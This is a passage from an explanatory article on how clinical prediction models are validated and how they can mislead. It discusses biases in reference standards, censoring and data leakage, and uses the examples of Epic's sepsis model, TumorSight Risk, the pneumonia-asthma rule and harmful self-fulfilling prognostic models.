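Excluding patients can also hide a model's failures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the second version of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients means detecting only about 42% of all septic patients.

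A prognostic study needs the same starting point for every patient. Suppose some patients enter on the day of diagnosis and others at their first specialist visit a year later. The second group excludes anyone who died during that year, so observed survival looks too good and a correct model appears to overestimate the risk.

### How researchers establish the truth

A diagnostic study compares the model with a reference standard, the best available way to tell whether the disease is present. An imperfect reference standard can make even a perfect model look flawed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the reference standard misses 10% of them and wrongly labels 5% of the other 800 as diseased. It labels 220 patients as diseased, but only 180 of them have the disease. A model that classified all 1,000 patients correctly would appear to have a sensitivity of 180/220,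 or 82%.

Measured accuracy will instead be too high if the model and the reference standard share the same mistakes. For example, a model trained on radiologists' reports may overlook the same small tumours as the radiologists, and these misses won't count as errors if similar reports serve as the reference standard. Researchers can reduce both overestimates and underestimates of accuracy by asking several experts to read each case independently, or by adding tissue results and follow-up to the reference standard.

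Verification bias arises when the model's result, or the suspicion behind it, influences who gets the reference test. For example, suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. It flags 80 of the patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 without. Doctors then biopsy everyone it flags but only one in ten of the rest. The biopsied patients include 82 with cancer, 80 of whom the model flagged, and 171 without, 81 of whom it cleared. Based on these patients alone, the model appears to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 47%. To avoid this bias, researchers can give the reference test to everyone, or to everyone the model flags and a random sample of the rest, and then weight the results to account for the sampling.

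Sepsis studies have a form of this bias that is hard to remove. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that depends on doctors' orders, so if nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the study counted that patient as not having it. If the model also missed the sepsis, the study counted its prediction as correct.

A prognostic study uses follow-up to determine whether the predicted outcome occurred, so it must state a time horizon. Changing the horizon changes the measured performance even when the scores stay the same. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems, the AUC for individual scores was 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours and 0.76 for sepsis at any time during the stay.

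For some patients, follow-up ends before the horizon because they move away, withdraw or joined the study too recently. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose 50 patients have completed five years of follow-up and ten have relapsed, two in the first year and eight later. Another 50 joined a year ago, and two of those have relapsed. Counting everyone else as relapse-free gives a five-year risk of 12/100, or 12%. Leaving out the 48 patients with incomplete follow-up gives 12/52, or 23%. The standard method includes each patient for as long as they were observed. In the first year 4 of 100 relapsed, and in the next four years 8 of the 48 still under observation did, so the five-year risk is 1 − (96/100) × (40/48), or 20%. If researchers treated 12% as the true risk, a well-calibrated model would appear to overpredict.

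*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* notes that developers have typically used logistic regression for short-term outcomes and Cox regression for longer-term ones. Cox regression can use data from patients with incomplete follow-up, but like the calculation above, it assumes that patients who leave have the same later risk as similar patients who stay. If patients drop out because they are getting worse, the estimated risk will be too low.

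A competing event, such as death from another cause, makes the outcome impossible. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 elderly cancer patients die of heart disease in the first year, and that 70 of the other 700 relapse in the second. The two-year risk of relapse is 7%. Treating the deaths as censoring would give 10%, because this method assumes that the patients who died would otherwise have relapsed at the same rate as the survivors. Models built this way overpredict most in old and frail patients. Researchers can avoid the error by estimating the cumulative incidence, the share of all patients who have the outcome by the horizon.

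### What the model may use as input

Archived records make it easy to give a model information that would not exist at the moment of prediction. If a doctor has already put a drain into a collapsed lung, the drain shows on the X-ray, and a model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It will do well on the archive but badly on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Measured accuracy is also too high when the reference standard includes one of the model's inputs, because the model and the standard then agree partly by construction.

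In a forecast, the leak comes from data recorded after the time of the prediction. The number of clinic visits in the year after diagnosis may predict survival very well, but only because patients who die early make fewer visits. The usual sign of a leak is an AUC that seems too good for the problem and falls sharply when researchers remove the suspect input or use only data from before doctors acted.

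### Later treatment and old data

Treatment that starts after the prediction can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, which was accurate under the care in its development data. Doctors at a new hospital treat everyone with a forecast that high, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 20% then have the outcome, so the model appears to overpredict. Its AUC may also fall, because the patients it ranked highest now have the outcome about as often as those in the middle.

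Leaving out the treated patients skews the validation sample toward healthier people, because doctors chose sicker patients for treatment. If the model is meant to forecast risk under current care, researchers should report who received which treatments and compare them with the treatments in the development data. Estimating what would have happened without treatment requires causal assumptions.

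Forecasts also go out of date before anyone can check them. A study of ten-year outcomes that reports in 2026 needs patients who entered by 2016. If treatment has improved since then, a model based on their outcomes will overestimate risk for today's patients, and nobody can confirm this directly for another decade. In the meantime, researchers can check one- or two-year risks in recent patients. Diagnostic models age too, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners, but developers can recheck them much sooner.

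### Measuring performance

Validating a diagnosis usually means comparing one prediction per patient with one answer. Forecasts over several years need versions of the usual performance measures that allow for censoring. The C-index, a common choice, is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the outcome first. Researchers should also check calibration at the forecast horizon. They can calculate net benefit for both kinds of model once they know the treatment threshold.

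When a model updates its score every few minutes, researchers must also choose which scores to evaluate. Lichtner (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, distinguishes three strategies for sepsis models: using a single score from a fixed time before onset, the highest score during the stay, or every score. This choice can affect measured performance more than the choice of model does, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

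### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases were both flagged by the model and not treated with antibiotics in time.

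The two AUCs differed largely because the analyses labeled sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently and relied on billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not the hour it began. Without that hour, researchers cannot tell whether the model predicted sepsis or detected it after it had started.

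Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. They evaluated the first version three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time with an earlier cutoff.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
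| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test were treated as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could mean that a doctor was already treating the patient. The model detected sepsis well but did no better than chance as a forecast that could prompt earlier treatment.

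Much of the drop seems to come from predicting earlier with less data, rather than from the leak. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only scores from before the first order. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it depended on doctors' orders.

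Even a perfect forecast of the official onset of sepsis might come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use as their label. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description for a survey than when working on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

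Epic released the second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in the same patients at four health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the second version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new model does more than reflect what doctors already suspect.

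These figures use one summary score per stay, whereas doctors receive alerts one at a time. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 2% to 4%. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

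Tuttle and colleagues found a larger difference, with an AUC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. They explain how the per-stay method inflates the result. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score in the whole stay. These patients had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm. When the researchers simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, useful one.

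Two differences may explain why Tuttle and colleagues found a much lower per-prediction AUC than Wong and colleagues did. The Boston hospitals used the model without local tuning. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not get a higher AUC by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

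One clear advantage of the Boston study was that the model ran silently, so doctors never saw its scores. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the alerts were live. An alert might prompt the orders that define sepsis, and so could help make the model's prediction come true. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and the older version had already been sending alerts.

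### New trials in schizophrenia

External validation can fail even when researchers measure the outcome the same way everywhere. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used five international randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five had a placebo group, the same symptom scale and an assessment at four weeks. The trials enrolled 1,962 patients between 2004 and 2009, and 1,513 of them had the data needed for the analysis. Two trials involved adults with chronic illness, and the other three involved adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers.

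The researchers gave the models 217 variables from the start of each trial, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. The models forecast which patients would meet standard criteria for remission after four weeks. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
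|---|---|---|
| Same patients that the model learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is due to overfitting, as the models had learned chance patterns in their training data. This is unsurprising with so many variables and so few patients. The trial in older adults, for example, had 99 patients, of whom 24 went into remission. The models lost most of their remaining predictive ability in other trials, and training on four trials at once did not restore it. The results were similar with other definitions of improvement and a second type of algorithm.

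Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, although the models also did poorly between the most similar trials. The trials may not have recorded important predictors, such as patients' social circumstances or how their symptoms changed over time. Or outcomes may depend on features of a trial, such as how it recruited patients. A model cannot learn the effects of these features from one trial because they are the same for everyone in it. We cannot tell from the results which explanation is right. Remission rates ranged from 24% to 47% across the trials, and such differences can lower balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off even if the model ranks patients just as well. But balanced accuracy was only 0.60 within each trial, so the models had little predictive information to transfer to other trials.

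The study shows that testing a model on a held-back sample from the study it was trained on gives little assurance that it will work elsewhere. It covers only one disease and a four-week outcome, so it does not show that forecasts in general fail to transfer. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, still performed well in women recruited later, but its target was a tissue diagnosis, which means much the same in any hospital.

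External validation also has to check the alert threshold. To catch 60% of septic patients with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more cases.

### TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and STARD-AI

Three guidelines help readers find these faults. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a diagnostic or prognostic prediction model. Authors should define the outcome and its time horizon, and explain how and when they assessed it. They should report how they handled missing data, which treatments patients received, how the development and test data differ, and how the model performs in different groups of patients. Other items cover the study protocol and access to data and code.

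STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies that measure the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test against a reference standard. It adds 18 new or modified items to the STARD 2015 checklist, covering the datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and bias and fairness. STARD 2015 already asked for information that exposes spectrum and verification bias: how severe the disease was, what other conditions patients without it had, how many people received each test, and how much time passed between the two tests.

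PROBAST+AI is a tool for assessing a study rather than reporting one. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model, 18 about how they evaluated it, and six items on whether the study fits the reader's purpose. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the topics include whether the inputs are available at the time of intended use, when the outcome was measured, and whether information leaked between development and test data.

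A study's model development and evaluation get separate ratings because a badly built model can still be tested well. The first Epic model, which had antibiotics among its inputs, is an example. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a high rating for concern in any one domain of either part gives that whole part a high rating. A paper can also satisfy every reporting item and still describe a biased study, so a completed TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI checklist is not evidence that a model works.

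### TumorSight Risk

In October 2026 the FDA cleared TumorSight Risk, software from SimBioSys that uses an MRI scan, pathology and clinical data to forecast whether breast cancer will return. It is for women with stage I to IIIA tumours that respond to hormones and lack high levels of the growth protein HER2. The software is designed to give a score from 0 to 100 before surgery.

OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports a validation in 2,138 patients from several centres. The researchers used existing records but specified the main analysis in advance. Five-year recurrence-free survival was 95.5% in the 1,815 women in the low-risk group and 89.6% in the 323 in the high-risk group. At ten years the figures were 88.9% and 69.6%. The hazard ratio, which compares recurrence rates in the two groups, was 2.81. After adjustment for clinical factors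 it was still 2.18 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.52), so the score probably adds something to what doctors already know.

A hazard ratio does not show how well the risk categories identify the women whose cancer returns. The reported percentages imply about 34 events within five years in the high-risk group and 82 in the low-risk group, so roughly seven in ten events occurred in women whom the software had classed as low risk. OncLive reports no AUC, C-index or comparison of predicted with observed risks. The software can also class a woman as intermediate risk, but the survival results cover only the low-risk and high-risk groups.

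The ten-year figures depend heavily on the correction for censoring. During the study, 183 women (8.5%) had a recurrence, but the survival estimates imply that about 14% of the women would have an event within ten years. Many had not yet been followed that long, and recurrence-free survival usually counts deaths as well as recurrences. The analysis of years five to ten included 167 of the 323 high-risk women, and the confidence interval for their ten-year survival runs from 59% to 78%.

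SimBioSys's chief executive told Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears First MRI-Derived AI Software for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, that the software could help doctors and patients "approach treatment decisions with greater clarity and confidence". The validation supports a narrower claim. The researchers concluded that the score is informative independently of the therapy given, meaning that it still separates higher from lower risk after accounting for treatment. This does not mean that treatment does not affect risk, or that women with high scores benefit more from treatment.

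Standard care for these tumours includes years of hormone-blocking drugs, so a woman with a low score may be doing well because she takes them. Her score is therefore not a reason to stop taking them. To decide about chemotherapy, she and her oncologist need to know her risk without chemotherapy and how much chemotherapy would lower it. The reported results give neither figure because they group women by score and not by treatment.

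## How an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong treatment

Like TumorSight Risk, most forecasts learned from medical records give the risk under current care, so they may stop being correct once doctors use them to change who gets treated. In the earlier hypothetical example, 46% was the correct forecast for women with ovarian cancer in a hospital that gave 80% of them a certain drug. If doctors there stopped giving the drug because they considered 46% low enough to manage without it, the risk would rise to 70%.

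Developers usually handle past treatment in one of three ways. They include it as an input to the model, build the model only on patients who all had it or all did not, or ignore it. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a "causal blind spot" in each approach.

### Treatment as an input

If treatment is one of a model's inputs, a doctor can switch it from "yes" to "no" and compare the two predicted risks. With the PREDICT equations, this comparison makes blood pressure drugs look harmful. The smoker in the preprint by van Geloven and colleagues has a predicted risk of 11% on the drugs and 8% off them. For a 75-year-old smoker in the published version, the figures are 15% and 11%. In each case, both forecasts may still be accurate, one for people who take the drugs and the other for people who don't. People on these drugs probably do have more heart attacks and strokes, because of a history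 of high blood pressure that the equations leave out.

Adding the missing history would help with this problem, but there are two others. One comes from the choice of patients. Several models built on heart patients forecast lower mortality for those with obesity. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so a heart patient without obesity is more likely to have another cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may be more dangerous. Gaining weight would not remove that cause, so the forecasts are no reason to advise thin patients to gain weight.

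The other problem arises when a model's inputs include a consequence of the treatment or habit in question. A model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million UK adults, predicted a lower risk for smokers than for non-smokers. Its inputs included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were in a similar state and left out part of the damage that smoking does. The researchers had warned against interpreting their results causally, but policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

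### Only treated or only untreated patients

Leaving out everyone who had a treatment can still give the wrong estimate of the risk without it. If the PREDICT researchers had used only people who were not taking blood pressure drugs, their model would still have given the 75-year-old a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned from people who were healthy enough not to need the drugs. The approach works for records from before a treatment existed, because nobody was choosing who went without it.

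Excluding people who start the drugs later also introduces immortal time bias. People who stay well for years have more time to start treatment, and so to be excluded, than people who have a heart attack in the first month. The remaining group therefore looks sicker than it should.

Models built only on treated patients are common in intensive care. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. A systematic review found 58 studies of models that forecast outcomes for ECMO patients, and all of them used data only from patients who had received ECMO. In 11 of these studies, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO in new patients. At best, such a model estimates survival with ECMO for the kind of patient doctors already choose to treat. It doesn't estimate survival without ECMO, and it may be wrong for patients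 whom doctors would have turned down. EuroSCORE, which forecasts death after heart surgery, has the same weakness as a guide to whether to operate, because everyone in its development data had the surgery.

### Ignoring treatment

If developers ignore treatment that people start after the forecast is made, their model predicts risk under current care. QRISK3, which UK general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins, forecasts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Suppose that people with certain characteristics have a 12% risk without statins and an 8% risk with them, and that 60% of them soon start taking one. The forecast for this group is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 12% = 9.6%. A doctor who offers statins when the forecast is 10% or above would not offer them to these people, even though their risk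 without statins is 12%.

A forecast of high risk is also hard to act on. It may lead a doctor to conclude that the patient needs more aggressive treatment, but it contains no information about how patients fare on treatments that past doctors did not give. It is often unclear what "current care" consisted of.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of this problem comes from a project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Many people with pneumonia can recover at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay, and the researchers wanted a model that could identify them. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting death in hospital from findings such as age, temperature and blood tests. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom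 died. The models predicted deaths well. For seven of the eight, at most two patients died among the tenth of the 4,352 test patients, about 435 people, that the model rated safest.

One method produced rules that a doctor could read, such as that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned this method by penalizing a wrong "low risk" label more than a wrong "high risk" one. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules classed 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them (1%) died, which is about the rate the project's doctors thought acceptable.

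*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that a machine learning method had learned: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. According to the paper, hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a lecture that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule and sent pneumonia patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

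The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The researchers knew of ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible weight that the researchers could change.

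Later work supports their caution. Caruana and colleagues used the same 14,199 patients to fit a newer kind of transparent model, which graphs each input's contribution. Asthma again lowered the forecast risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and notes that the rules from the 1990s had not covered chest pain or heart disease, so reading those rules had exposed only part of the problem.

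An expert can remove a dangerous recommendation by deleting the asthma term or reversing its sign, but this does not show what the risk would be at home, because the data contain no patients treated at home. Both early papers state the assumption that patients with a very low risk in hospital would also have a low risk as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues considered a trial that would randomise patients to home or hospital, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They instead proposed randomising clinicians to work with or without the model, and called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for improving care.

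*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a follow-up study led by Cooper, changed the outcome being predicted. It counted death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for certain reasons as bad outcomes. A patient with asthma who recovered after such an admission would no longer make asthma look protective. But a patient whose treatment prevented all of these outcomes would still look low-risk.

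The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues do not report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how the others fared without it. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* suggests another explanation. Among women with pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), those who also had asthma were less likely to die in hospital, and the researchers thought these women might have been admitted with milder illness. If that also happened in the US hospitals, some patients with asthma might have been safe at home, whereas the intensive-care explanation implies that they needed hospital care. A model could accurately forecast deaths in hospital under either explanation.

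### Self-fulfilling predictions

If a hospital had sent patients with asthma home and many had died, staff would have seen that the forecasts were wrong. Other harmful uses of a model can make its forecasts look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital reserves the treatment for those predicted to live longest. The model forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

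Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. A model correctly predicts these rates. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, and that group's six-month survival falls to 30%. In an appendix to the 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in the fast group.

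| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 70/120 = 58% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Specificity | 50/80 = 63% | 70/100 = 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises by 0.10. If radiotherapy does not help patients with slow-growing tumours, as van Amsterdam and colleagues assume, the hospital has chosen the wrong group to treat. Treating only the fast group would have halved the use of radiotherapy without causing any more deaths.

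The example is invented, but doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score, which is meant to prevent futile treatment in small cell lung cancer, and the rationing of ventilators during a pandemic. They also warn that an accurate model gives a poor prognosis to patients whom hospitals have treated poorly in the past. If doctors then reserve effective treatment for people with better prognoses, these patients miss out on it again.

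Testing the model on new patients may not reveal the harm. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) considers a similar model for advanced lung cancer. If doctors keep treating everyone during the test, the forecasts are accurate because treatment hasn't changed. If doctors act on the forecasts, patients with fast-growing tumours do even worse, and the model still ranks patients correctly. The model could therefore pass the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for prediction models, which allows developers to ignore treatment.

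### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off, which only one group exceeds. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it worsens the outcome in either group, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

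In this setting, treatment changes for only one group. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the lower predicted probability loses treatment. If they used to treat no one, the group with the higher predicted probability gains it. When treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups, either change widens the gap between their outcome rates and the AUC rises. When treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls.

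A useful model can appear to get worse when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model sorts people into a high-risk and a low-risk group of 100 each. Without a preventive drug, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group have a heart attack, and the model's AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their risk and prevents 20 heart attacks. The AUC drops to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, those 20 heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

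| Outcome predicted, and who gets treated | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

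This result does not depend on the model's AUC before deployment, so good external validation does not protect against harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which treatment was beneficial on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with an AUC gain of more than 0.1. Because the simulations used no patient data, they cannot show how common such models are in hospitals.

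Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a benefit to patients might also explain low AUCs such as the one found for Epic's first sepsis model. This is possible in principle, but the analysis by Kamran and colleagues points to a simpler explanation for Epic's model, since its AUC was high when late scores were included and fell when only early ones were counted.

### Calibration before and after deployment

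Poor calibration after deployment can be a sign of harm or of benefit. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have flagged the model, because it predicted 50% survival in the fast group and only 30% survived. The check would also have flagged the model in the heart attack example, where it predicted that 40% would have a heart attack and only 20% did.

Good calibration both before and after deployment is also less reassuring than it sounds. Let π₀(x) be 1 if doctors treated group x before the model arrived and 0 if they did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the new policy. With P₀ and P₁ as the probabilities of the outcome before and after, and τ(x) as the treatment effect,

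P₁(Y∣x) − P₀(Y∣x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × τ(x)

For the fast-growing tumours, the product is (0 − 1) × (50% − 30%), or −20 percentage points. If the model was calibrated before deployment and still is afterwards, the left side must be zero for every group, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or treatment has no effect on the group's outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is true for the outcome the model predicts, but not in general. Suppose the hospital had used its survival model to treat only patients at high risk of death. It would have treated the fast group and not the slow group. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, so the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a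 treatment that did not help them.

Updating the model does not solve the problem either. After the harmful policy begins, a developer could refit the model to predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The new forecast would be accurate as long as doctors kept withholding radiotherapy, and it would seem to give them even more reason to withhold it. Hospitals therefore need to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

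### How far the result reaches

The harm would occur even if doctors did not follow the cut-off strictly. If they withheld radiotherapy from only half of the fast group, survival in that group would fall to 40% and the AUC would still rise, to 0.65.

The assumption that doctors used to treat everyone or no one is more important. If they had instead treated half of each group, with the same 70% and 50% survival, then treating only the slow group might change survival to 80% and 30%, or to 90% and 40%, depending on how well the treatment works in each group. The AUC rises from 0.60 in both cases, to 0.75 in the first and 0.77 in the second. But average survival falls from 60% to 55% in the first case and rises to 65% in the second, so the direction of the change in AUC no longer shows whether patients are better off overall.

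The calibration theorem also weakens when there are more than two kinds of patient. A model may give the same score to people who respond differently to treatment. If a new policy raises survival by ten percentage points in half of them and lowers it by ten in the other half, the model stays calibrated even though the policy has harmed many patients. The AUC can also change because the hospital starts to see different patients, whereas the theory assumes that the patient population stays the same.

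The definition of harm is narrow too, since it counts only the predicted outcome. Withdrawing a drug that raises survival by one percentage point is harmful by this definition, even if the drug makes every patient who takes it miserable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test, and do not recommend it for judging new ones.

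### When a risk score is good enough

A risk score can still be a reasonable guide when trials show that a treatment prevents about the same fraction of bad outcomes in everyone. People at higher risk then gain more, as in the earlier example of anticoagulant drugs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help everyone, but high-risk patients most. If doctors use a score to offer such a drug to people who would otherwise go without, the predicted outcome can only improve. The score can worsen that outcome only if doctors use it to withhold the drug from people who would otherwise have received it.

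A doctor does not always need to know a patient's risk both with and without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that if the risk without treatment is low enough, treatment is unnecessary however well it works. Developers can measure this untreated risk directly in the control group of a trial, and can sometimes estimate it from ordinary records with methods that the next section describes.

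Scores like QRISK3 estimate risk under current care rather than risk without treatment, but if the relative effect of treatment is stable, the two can differ only by a limited amount. Suppose that statins prevent a third of events. The forecast would be two thirds of the untreated risk if everyone in the data had taken statins from the start, and equal to it if no one had. A forecast of 3% therefore means an untreated risk between 3% and 4.5%. A doctor who treats patients whose untreated risk is at least 10% can safely leave this patient untreated, provided the score is otherwise well calibrated. With a forecast of 9.6%, the untreated risk could be as high as 14.4%, so the doctor can't tell from the score alone whether it reaches 10%.

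This defence fails for the radiotherapy model because the treatment works much better in one group than in the other. It also fails for pneumonia because nobody knows what fraction of deaths hospital care prevents in patients with asthma. A patient whose risk of death is 1% if treated in hospital would have a 2% risk at home if hospital care prevents half of deaths, and a 10% risk if it prevents nine in ten.

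## Estimating a patient's risk under each treatment

In *Prediction under interventions*, a seminar for biostatisticians, Van Geloven (2024) divides predicting a patient's risk under a specific treatment into four steps. The modeller states exactly which risk the decision requires, estimates it under explicit causal assumptions, checks the estimates against outcomes under the same treatment, and tests whether patients do better when doctors use the model. A model that does well in the third step may still fail the fourth because, as *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out, its effect on patients also depends on whether doctors consult it, what they decide, and whether the patient then gets the treatment.

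### The Leiden review

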